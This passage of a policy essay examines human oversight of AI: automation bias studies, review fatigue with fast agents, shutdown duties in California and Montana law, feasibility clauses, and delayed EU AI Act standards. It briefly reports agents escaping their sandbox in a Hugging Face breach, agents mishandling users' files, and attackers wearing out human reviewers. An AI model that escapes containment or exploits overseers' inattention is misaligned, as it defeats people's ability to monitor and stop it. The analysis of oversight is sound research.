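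Training doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. Since only half the cases came with flawed advice, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

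People also miss errors in work that an AI agent has done for them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed them.

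A better display may not make people much more accurate at overseeing a system. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, one participant believed a log entry stating that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, though the cart held two. On a task that involved working out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. For the last study, the researchers built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study may have been too small to detect a modest improvement in accuracy.

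### When overriding makes things worse

An overseer can also overrule a system that is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

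Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share e of them wrong. The overseer catches a share c of the errors and wrongly reverses a share f of the correct decisions. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if

ec > (1 − e)f.

If a system is wrong 5% of the time, an overseer who catches half the errors but reverses 3% of the correct decisions raises the error rate to 5.35%. To lower the error rate, this overseer would have to reverse fewer than 2.6% of the correct decisions. If the system were wrong only 1% of the time, the limit would be about 0.5%. The task therefore becomes harder as systems improve, and people's attention also gets worse. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of over-reliance when the automation was consistently accurate. This calculation counts all errors equally, though, and a hospital might gladly accept several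 needless second looks for each missed tumour it catches.

### Agents that act faster than anyone can review

All this assumes the overseer has time to check what the system does. Paul and Nandy describe an advisory agent that retrieves documents, scores a risk and makes a recommendation in under two seconds, which is too fast for anyone to intervene. An engineer can always make the agent wait for approval, so the obstacle is the volume of reviewing. An agent that acts every two seconds takes 1,800 actions an hour. If a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, keeping up would take 15 people working without a break.

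In practice, many users stop reviewing what an agent does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 the user had switched on automatic approval because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Users who did read the prompts could not always tell what they were approving. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while foreseeing the agent's mistakes, and that after enough prompts they stop paying attention to what they approve. Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit this by wearing reviewers out or showing them harmless-looking summaries, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus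 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

One substitute is to ask for approval only when it matters most. In Paul and Nandy's scheme, the agent must wait for approval before any irreversible action, while a person reviews reversible actions of moderate risk afterward, by a deadline. If one action in 200 is irreversible, the agent above would make nine requests an hour, and a single reviewer would have more than six minutes for each. The scheme fails if the software misidentifies which actions are irreversible, as it might with the setup script.

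For the remaining actions, Paul and Nandy propose checking a random sample, which is a good way to measure routine errors but a poor way to prevent rare ones. The agent takes 43,200 actions over a full day. If 1% of them are wrong, checking 300 at random will very probably find at least one error, as with the lender's records. But if a single action that day is disastrous, the sample has only a 0.7% chance of including it, and the check would happen after the harm was done.

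Limits on an agent's permissions work even when no human is paying attention. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete them. Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that regulators should look at an agent's permissions, its sandbox and the code that runs it, because these determine what it can do. Such limits are only as strong as the software that enforces them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of their sandbox. Limits also make an agent less useful, which gives firms a reason to loosen them.

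A mixture of these methods may count as effective oversight under Article 14, but this is unsettled. The Article requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", which leaves room for them. It is hard to read the Article as requiring a person to approve every step, because a firm could then comply only by employing many reviewers, who would soon stop reading what they approved.

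### Shutting a model down

A person who can't follow every step may still be able to stop the system. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to have this ability. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version, explains that before training began, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training, the model itself, and every modified copy under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar power over customers who used them to train such models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

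Its successor, SB 53, requires much less. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, and stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only". The enacted law appears to have dropped this requirement. Developers must describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but a description that doesn't mention shutdown could apparently comply.

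Montana's Right to Compute Act, also from 2025, applies to deployers, rather than developers, of AI that controls critical infrastructure. The bill as introduced required deployers to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. The final version appears to require only a reasonable risk management policy. The original requirement was feasible but could be expensive, because deployers would need to keep staff who could take over. A water company that has dismissed the staff who could run its plant by hand can't safely disable the AI.

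A developer can already shut down a model that runs on its own servers by ending the processes and refusing new requests. Shutting it down doesn't undo emails already sent or payments already made, and the developer must first notice that something is wrong. OpenAI could have stopped the agents in the Hugging Face breach at any time, but it discovered their role only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

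Once people have downloaded a model's published weights, its developer can take down the original files but can't delete the copies or switch them off. Whoever runs a copy can still stop it, so a bank that builds a credit-scoring system on an open-weight model can meet Article 14's requirement for a stop button. But no one can stop all the copies at once, including those run by people who don't want to stop. SB 1047 did not require this, because its shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. The committee assured open-source users that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". A legislature that wants to be able to recall a dangerous model has to act before the developer publishes the weights.

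### Whether a named overseer adds safety

Critics argue that naming a human overseer mainly gives an organisation someone to blame. Green cites a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where facial recognition software had picked out the wrong man and officials blamed the police work. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola doubts the assumption in American policy that accountability survives as long as a person reviews the output. The Commission's own researchers concluded in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

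But some overseers do better than others. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the West Point military academy a target identification task, then advice that was sometimes wrong. The cadets were better at judging when to trust an algorithm's advice than members of the public of similar age and education. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and high-stakes decisions, though the researchers can't prove that this made the difference. Green also found a partial exception to the general pattern in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect overrode some of a risk tool's mistaken scores.

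*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests why results on automation bias vary. Nine of the studies it collected found the bias and four did not. All four tested specialists on tasks like those in their jobs, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. Some of the reported bias may therefore come from participants who had no reason to care, which weakens any claim that people can never oversee machines.

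Experience also gives only limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation in breast imaging, found a far stronger protective effect of training but calls for larger studies to confirm it.

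The critics are right that naming an overseer is not enough. The overseer's working conditions matter at least as much as who is chosen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors if doing so took extra effort. Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that overseers often have many cases and little time (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases where the system is known to be wrong and making sure that overriding it doesn't harm their careers.

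An employer can do both today, and could keep adding known errors to the queue to measure how many its overseers catch. The AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it sets no limit on how many cases one person may handle in an hour and no minimum share of errors that person has to find.

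## Clauses that tie a duty to what is possible

Article 14 requires providers to enable human oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate". Legislators often attach a condition like this when they want a result but doubt that every firm can deliver it. Under a feasibility clause, a duty applies from the start but is limited to what is technically feasible or to the state of the art. Under a capability-triggered clause, a duty starts or tightens only once some technical capability exists. The clause is a readiness trigger if that capability is the means of complying, and a danger trigger if it is an AI model's power to cause a stated harm. Once a danger trigger is met, the duty applies whether or not anyone knows how to prevent the harm.

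How much such a clause requires in practice depends on who decides what is possible, who has to prove it, and whether the duty automatically becomes stricter as methods improve.

| Device | Example | Who decides | Who must prove what | Does the duty tighten by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility clause | Marking AI output under Article 50(2) of the AI Act | The provider at first, then regulators and courts | The provider, that its measures are adequate | Yes, as accepted practice improves |
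| Readiness trigger | Scanning orders under the UK's Online Safety Act | The regulator, using standards a minister has approved | The tool's developer, that it is accurate; the regulator, that an order is necessary and proportionate | No, the regulator must issue an order |
| Fixed date or number | Illinois's audits; Utah's prescribing pilot | The legislature or state officials | Nobody, once they have set the date or number | Illinois's duty tightens once; Utah's loosens |
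| Danger trigger in a statute | The AI Act's computing threshold | The legislature, though the Commission can adjust it | The provider, if it claims that its model is an exception | Only as developers train larger models |
| Danger trigger in a company's safety framework | Stronger safeguards at stated capability levels | The company | The state, if it accuses the company of breaking its own framework | Yes, unless the company rewrites the framework |

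### The wording of Article 50(2)

The duty to mark AI-generated content has a typical feasibility clause. EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the text. One sentence imposes the duty, and a second requires the marking to have four properties, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". The second sentence also lets providers consider "the specificities and limitations of various types of content", the costs, and "the generally acknowledged state of the art".

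The feasibility clause appears only in the second sentence. Read literally, it lets a provider argue that a robust mark is infeasible, but not that it cannot mark its output at all. The European Commission interprets the Article more generously in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Content generated in real time, as in a video game, may go unmarked if marking is infeasible, nobody records the content, and viewers know that AI made it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

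According to the guidelines, a solution is feasible if providers can implement it with currently available technology "within the specific technical architecture and operational environment concerned". They don't have to use a solution that nobody has developed or put on the market. The state of the art means accepted good practice, which can lag behind the latest research. Feasibility is "an objective notion", so it doesn't depend on a particular provider's resources or skills.

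### A provider that does no research

A small company that sells a writing assistant and has never studied watermarks would lose if it argued that no way of marking text is feasible. Working text watermarks exist, although moderate editing often defeats them, and the guidelines let a provider rely on a mark applied by the maker of the underlying model or by a specialist supplier. The company could point to the cost, but the Commission weighs cost mainly against the benefit to the public and expects it to excuse providers only in narrow cases.

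An argument based on the product's design is stronger. A firm that publishes its model's weights could say that no available watermark survives once users run the model themselves. That may be true of its "specific technical architecture", but the firm chose to release the model that way. The definition doesn't make clear whether a provider must choose a design in which marking works.

The argument that better watermarking isn't feasible is strongest when the whole industry makes it. If every provider stopped looking for better watermarks, accepted practice would stay where it is, and none would have to use a method that didn't exist. The European Commission expects providers to keep adapting their solutions as the state of the art evolves, but this only obliges them to follow progress made by others. According to Slaughter and May (2026), the Code of Practice encourages signatories to invest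 in research but doesn't require it. The Code also leaves forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI in content that has lost its marks, optional because the technique isn't mature enough. The clause therefore becomes stricter without amendment only if somebody, such as a university or a company selling watermarks, has another reason to improve them.

The Commission expects providers that haven't signed the Code to explain how their measures comply, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one, and warns that these providers may receive more requests for information. If such a provider claims that a measure is infeasible, it would have to explain why it can't do what its competitors have promised to do. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate, but Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) points out that a signature is not conclusive evidence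 of compliance.

### Accreditation before use

Section 121 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a platform or search engine to use "accredited technology" to scan for illegal content. On platforms, the order can cover terrorism content that users share publicly, and child sexual abuse content that they share publicly or privately, including in end-to-end encrypted messages.

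Ofcom, or someone it appoints, accredits technologies that meet minimum standards of accuracy. The Secretary of State approves and publishes those standards after taking Ofcom's advice. Ofcom can't order anyone to use a technology until it has been accredited, so this power depends on a technology meeting the standards first.

Before issuing an order, Ofcom must also obtain a report from a skilled person, warn the provider and let it respond. It must then consider the effects on free expression, the risk to privacy, and whether less intrusive measures would work, and conclude that the order is necessary and proportionate. An order to use a technology can last up to 36 months, and the provider can appeal.

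Section 121 also lets Ofcom order a provider to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find technology that meets the standards, but only for child sexual abuse content. A provider that tries hard and fails has not broken this duty. But for these orders, the Act removes free expression, privacy and less intrusive measures from the list of matters that Ofcom must particularly consider. Ofcom has to consider how far the technology has developed only when it sets the deadlines.

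### A condition that is not in the Act

In September 2023, during the bill's final debate in the House of Lords, the minister Lord Parkinson tried to reassure critics who were worried about encryption. Computing's *Government quietly U turns to avoid big tech showdown* quoted him as saying that a notice "can only be issued where technically feasible" and where the technology has been accredited. EFF, an American digital rights group that opposed the bill, called this "a notable step back". Computing reported that the government had amended the clause, but the Act does not make technical feasibility a condition for issuing a notice.

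Hansard's *Online Safety Bill* (2023) records an objection from Lord Moylan, a Conservative peer, that "technical feasibility is not built into the clause", so Ofcom would keep its power even if a platform said that compliance was impossible. Parkinson replied that Ofcom could not require a technology unless one existed that met the accuracy standards and had privacy safeguards. Moylan was not satisfied, and predicted that Ofcom or the courts, rather than Parliament, would end up deciding about encryption.

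The two men were talking about different kinds of feasibility. Parkinson was right that Ofcom can't order the use of a technology that nobody has accredited. But accreditation shows only that a tool can recognise illegal content, not that it can work on a particular service. A program might identify abuse images with few errors and still be unable to read an encrypted message. Under the Act, the provider must solve this problem by making whatever changes to the service's design are "necessary for the technology to be used effectively". If those changes would break the encryption, the provider's main protection is Ofcom's judgement of what is proportionate. British courts sometimes consult a minister's statements when a statute is ambiguous, but it would be hard to argue that the Act is ambiguous here, because Parliament did not include a feasibility condition.

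### How Ofcom proposed to measure accuracy

In its *Technology Notices consultation*, opened in December 2024, Ofcom proposed auditing every tool and possibly also testing those that passed. The consultation drew more than 800 responses, 782 of them from a single campaign supporting encryption. In May 2026 Ofcom advised the government to rely on audits. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing.

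Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026) describes how the audit would work. The tool's developer answers questions under four headings: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. An assessor gives each answer five points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, one if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or misleading. To pass, a tool needs at least 80% of the available points for its performance figures, 40% for every other objective, and 60% under each heading and overall.

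If there were five questions about performance figures, a developer with excellent evidence on four and none on the fifth would score exactly 80% and pass. A developer with weak evidence on all five would score only 20%. The scoring therefore rewards developers for measuring their tools thoroughly. Developers must measure the false positive rate, but the draft sets no maximum for it. An assessor could still decide that a tool with a poor rate was unsuitable for its intended setting, though another might disagree.

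The missing maximum matters because illegal content is rare on most services, so most of what a tool flags can be legal even if its false positive rate is low. Ofcom accepted in its *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to consultation* (2026) that these tools would mostly scan innocent material, but it chose not to require testing on particular datasets or with a fixed ratio of illegal to innocent content. Two developers could therefore report figures that are not comparable.

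There is a case for flexible standards. Ofcom wanted principles that would suit tools for both terrorism and child abuse content, and noted that judging terrorism content can depend heavily on context. A maximum strict enough for software that matches known images might exclude every tool that has to interpret a conversation. Parliament or the minister could have solved this by setting a separate maximum for each kind of tool.

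Ofcom also rejected a suggestion from the company Cyacomb to accredit image matching as a general method, and will assess each product separately. It will consider the risks to encryption only when it decides whether to send an order to a particular service. X asked for tools to be evaluated on its own platform, but Ofcom replied that it will not know at the accreditation stage which service might have to use them.

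### The position in 2026

Section 121 came into force in January 2024, but two years later, in February, Ofcom (2026) told Parliament that this part of the regime "is not active" because the standards did not yet exist. Ofcom had expected to advise on them in 2025. The government published *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse).

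Ofcom had said it could consider developing an accreditation scheme only after this publication. It must then accredit at least one product before it can order anyone to use one. In June, Griffiths (2026) told the government in *Letter from Oliver Griffiths to Ollie Ilott* that Ofcom's programme of work, which includes accreditation, would need "both extra resources and clear prioritisation". Most of the delay so far has come from setting the standards, so it is weak evidence of whether the technology works.

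Ofcom may now be able to begin the process of ordering a platform to try to build a scanner, even though it can't yet order the platform to use one. An order to develop technology requires published standards, but the Act doesn't require Ofcom to have accredited any technology first. Ofcom's *Technology accreditation feasibility study report* seems to conflict with this reading, since it treats the accreditation scheme as a precondition for orders in general.

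A readiness trigger can also go unmet because the people who could meet it don't want to. A company that sells scanning tools has every reason to apply for accreditation, but a messaging service that has invented a good scanner and doesn't want to use it would be foolish to submit it for accreditation.

### Dates and patient numbers

A legislature can set a date for a duty to begin instead of judging when the technology is ready. Illinois's frontier AI law takes effect at the start of 2027 but requires annual independent audits of large developers only from 2028. Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law with such a requirement. The extra year gives auditors time to prepare, and everyone knows when the duty begins. But the legislature has to predict when auditors will be ready. If they still have no reliable way to test for deception in 2028, the audits will begin anyway and may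 have to concentrate on whether a developer followed its own procedures. Nobody has to use good methods before 2028, even if they are available earlier.

The European Commission proposed that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start once technical standards were available, but legislators chose fixed dates instead.

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that relaxes physician review in stages as software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision after the software makes it. After that, a physician reviews only a weekly sample.

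These numbers provide some evidence of safety. If physicians find no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%, and if they still have found none after 500, it is about 0.6%. But a dangerous mistake that occurs once in 10,000 prescriptions would have only a 5% chance of appearing among the first 500. That risk is tolerable here because the software can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, but it would not be for chemotherapy. The count measures only how much a system has been used, so a safer rule would move to the next stage only if the reviews had found fewer errors than a limit set by the state.

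### Thresholds of danger

The AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold.

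Developers can predict when they will reach the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold, while training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just above. The two models might be equally dangerous. If a better training method later halved the computation needed to produce the same abilities, new models as capable as these two would fall below the threshold, and the Commission would have to notice and respond.

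Companies' safety frameworks use thresholds that are closer to the danger itself. In a typical framework, the company promises certain safeguards once a model can, for example, give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their thresholds, and to follow it. This gives the promises legal force, but each company decides where its thresholds are and what happens when a model crosses them.

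In May 2025 Anthropic applied its next level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. The safeguards included filters on the model's output and better protection against theft of its weights. The trigger worked as intended, since the company acted without waiting for proof of danger. But in the same month Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered some insiders with access to the systems that process its models' weights.

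### When the promised safeguard has not been invented

A feasibility clause requires only safeguards that already exist, and a readiness trigger takes effect only once the required safeguard is available. But a danger trigger can take effect before anyone has invented the safeguard it requires, because safeguards may not improve as fast as models do. For example, a company might promise that any model able to design new pathogens will have safeguards that no jailbreak can defeat. If the model is built before such safeguards exist, more effort won't be enough for the company to keep its promise.

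When a law requires a safeguard that nobody can build yet, whether a company can comply depends on how the duty is worded. The company can't meet a duty to have the safeguard, but it can always meet a duty not to release the model without it, because it can keep the model to itself, however much revenue it loses. Withholding the model may not be enough if the missing safeguard is protection against theft. In that case the danger begins when the company trains the model, so the duty has to cover training as well as release.

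The company also has easier ways to avoid keeping its promise. It can conclude that the model has not quite crossed the threshold, which is tempting when the tests are uncertain and the company runs them itself. It can also change the framework. SB 53 allows this, but a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The public would learn that the company had dropped the promise, but the state could not enforce it.

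Companies have used this freedom. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment and separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that some of the strongest safeguards might be out of reach for any company acting alone. That may well be true, but the original commitment was meant for cases where a company could not put the necessary safeguards in place.

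In April 2025, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

The EU's AI Office discussed clauses like this with the signatories of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models in Brussels on 17 July 2026. Uuk reports that the Office said companies could invoke them only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedures.

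The argument for these "marginal-risk" clauses is that if a poisoner can already get help from one company's model, a second unsafe model adds little danger, so a more careful company would lose customers while preventing little harm. This is reasonable for two models with the same abilities, but it gets weaker when companies apply it repeatedly. If each new release is allowed to add 10% to the risk already on the market, ten releases could multiply that risk by about 2.6, though each company can truthfully say that it added little. A regulator could prevent this by measuring every release against a fixed baseline. It would also need to verify that the competitor's model was as dangerous as claimed, since the company making the claim would profit from it.

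These clauses also have little to do with feasibility. A competitor that releases an unsafe model makes safeguards more expensive for others to keep, but no harder to build.

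## Leaving the method to technical standards

Legislators who can't say how firms should meet a duty can also state the duty in general terms and ask technical bodies to work out the method. The EU uses this approach, called standards deferral, to regulate machinery, medical devices, radio equipment and, under the AI Act, high-risk AI systems.

### How a standard gains legal force

The Act sets an essential requirement, such as the "appropriate" level of robustness in Article 15. The European Commission then asks CEN and CENELEC, two standards organisations independent of the EU, to write a standard. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts to the drafting committee for AI, Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). Its drafts go out for public enquiry, during which people in the member countries can comment and the national bodies vote.

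CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standard, and the Commission checks it against the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard that accurately reflects the law is then cited in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. This makes it a harmonised standard, and authorities must presume that a provider that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers.

Providers may use a method other than the one in a standard, but they must then typically prove that it protects people at least as well (Pouget, 2023, *The EU's AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards That Do Not Exist*). Proving this can be expensive. Until 2025, no standard was available for certain cybersecurity duties on radio equipment, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan to pay an outside assessor instead of assessing their own products.

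The system assumes that experts already have a method to write down. A committee can standardise a test of cement because engineers know how to test cement. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus, as published by the Council of the EU, describes AI standards as documents "which provide technical solutions for providers of high-risk AI systems". Pouget, who had published research on verifying AI systems, doubted in January 2023 that such solutions existed for neural networks. He argued that nobody had tests that would have revealed these systems' failures, so the failures did not come from engineers skipping known tests.

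*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Commission's request required standards to reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art and to contain concrete, verifiable specifications, including testing procedures. A committee can't meet both requirements where the state of the art includes no reliable test.

### The missed deadlines

The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the final Act was published, and set a deadline of April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline. A second request, issued that spring, moved it to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. The high-risk duties were due to begin that month, so firms would have had almost no time to apply the standards.

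In a 2025 newsletter, Adam Leon Smith, who has worked on AI standards, gave several reasons for the delay. The work was complex, the standards organisations had limited resources, and JTC 21 was one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, which made consensus slow. He also wrote that the EU was asking for standards "in areas where there is no existing state of the art".

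In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures that their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. They also allowed publication without a further formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

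The quality management draft, the first to reach an enquiry, failed its vote in January 2026. Too few countries voted in favour, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. ETUC's February 2026 edition reports that the draft received 1,288 comments, which the committee planned to work through at a five-day meeting in London.

### A start date that would have waited

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would have made the start of the high-risk duties depend on the standards. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that the Commission would first have had to confirm that harmonised standards or other compliance tools were available. The duties would have begun six months after that for uses such as hiring and credit, and twelve months after for AI in products already covered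 by EU safety law. Without the Commission's confirmation, they would have begun on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

This was a readiness trigger with a final deadline. The words "other compliance tools" would have given the Commission considerable discretion, since it might have started the countdown with its own guidance while JTC 21 was still drafting. The trigger would also have depended on whether the tools existed, not how well they worked. A standard that required providers to choose a suitable robustness test could have satisfied it even if no suitable test existed.

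In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They accepted that some reasons for the delay might be "at least partially objective", but worried about its effect on fundamental rights. Their suggestion was sensible, because a provider doesn't need a European standard to tell customers about weaknesses it has already found. The legislators postponed the transparency duties for high-risk systems along with the rest.

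Business groups agreed that the duties should be delayed but disagreed on whether the delay should depend on standards. Niestadt reports that SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the start date tied to standards and official guidance, and two telecoms associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, asked for fixed dates instead.

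Parliament and the Council both rejected the condition, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The final law entered into force on 27 July 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its fixed dates are the two that the Commission had proposed as final deadlines, so the duties cannot start earlier, as they could have under the Commission's proposal. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that the tools were ready, its version would have brought the hiring and credit duties into force that July.

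Fixed dates let firms know well ahead when they must comply. Under the condition, a bank might have learned only six months ahead when its credit-scoring system had to comply. Experts from companies that wanted more time would also have had a reason to contest drafts of the standards, because this could have delayed the duties up to the final deadline. With fixed dates, a late standard doesn't automatically give firms more time. But the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standards for them are unfinished, and legislators who have moved the dates once can do so again.

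### The standards in late 2026

JTC 21 had 18 published standards and 35 in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The table lists the main standards for high-risk duties, including later entries from the catalogue of DIN, the German standards body. "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Main article of the Act | Latest known step |
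|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | In force as a harmonised standard since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft listed by DIN for January 2027 |
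| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias and data quality | 10 | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Projects begun in August 2026 |

The revised quality management standard passed in June, and CEN and CENELEC published it in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says the Commission's decision gave it legal force on 14 October. The standard mainly supports Article 17, which concerns how a provider organises and documents its work, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything." A provider that follows it gets a presumption that its management system is adequate, but not that its AI is accurate.

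Accuracy and robustness have fared worst. In December 2025, ETUC expected a joint draft on both to go to enquiry on 11 February 2026. By July, the number reserved for that draft had been assigned to transparency, and accuracy and robustness were no longer on Luxembourg's list. On 4 August, DIN registered them as two separate new projects. The drafters can presumably reuse their earlier text.

Little time remains to finish the standards on accuracy and robustness. The quality management standard took almost nine months to get from the end of its enquiry to the Official Journal. At that pace, the enquiries on accuracy and robustness would have to close by about mid-March 2027 for the standards to gain legal force before the first duties begin. Even then, providers would have no time to put them into practice.

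### What caused the delay

According to ETUC, the Commission told JTC 21 in November 2025 that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. Niestadt's briefing also cites late guidance and member states' slowness in naming authorities and assessors. More staff and better organisation could fix these problems, but not the missing science that Smith points to.

The quality management standard helps to separate the causes of delay, because it needed hardly any new science. It covers governance, documentation and control over how a firm develops its systems, and an international standard on AI management had existed since 2023, although it did not cover everything in the Act. CEN and CENELEC still published the European standard more than fourteen months after the original deadline. Committee procedure and a shortage of people can therefore cause a delay that long on their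 own. Smith mentions that the revision of a European cement standard has taken over a decade, which nobody attributes to a lack of scientific knowledge.

The Commission's late instructions probably added to the delay. JTC 21 began work under a request written before the Act was final, and didn't receive one based on the final text until 2025. Guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also late, but they matter more to firms working out whether the Act applies to them than to engineers drafting tests. Missing authorities were a separate reason to postpone the duties. They don't slow the drafting, but a provider that needs an outside assessment can't get one until an authority has approved the assessors.

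The drafts on accuracy and robustness are behind those on quality management and logging, most likely because they lack general methods, while ordinary methods exist for the other two. But the evidence is only suggestive. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a public appeal for experts to join the drafting, is consistent with a shortage of either volunteers or knowledge.

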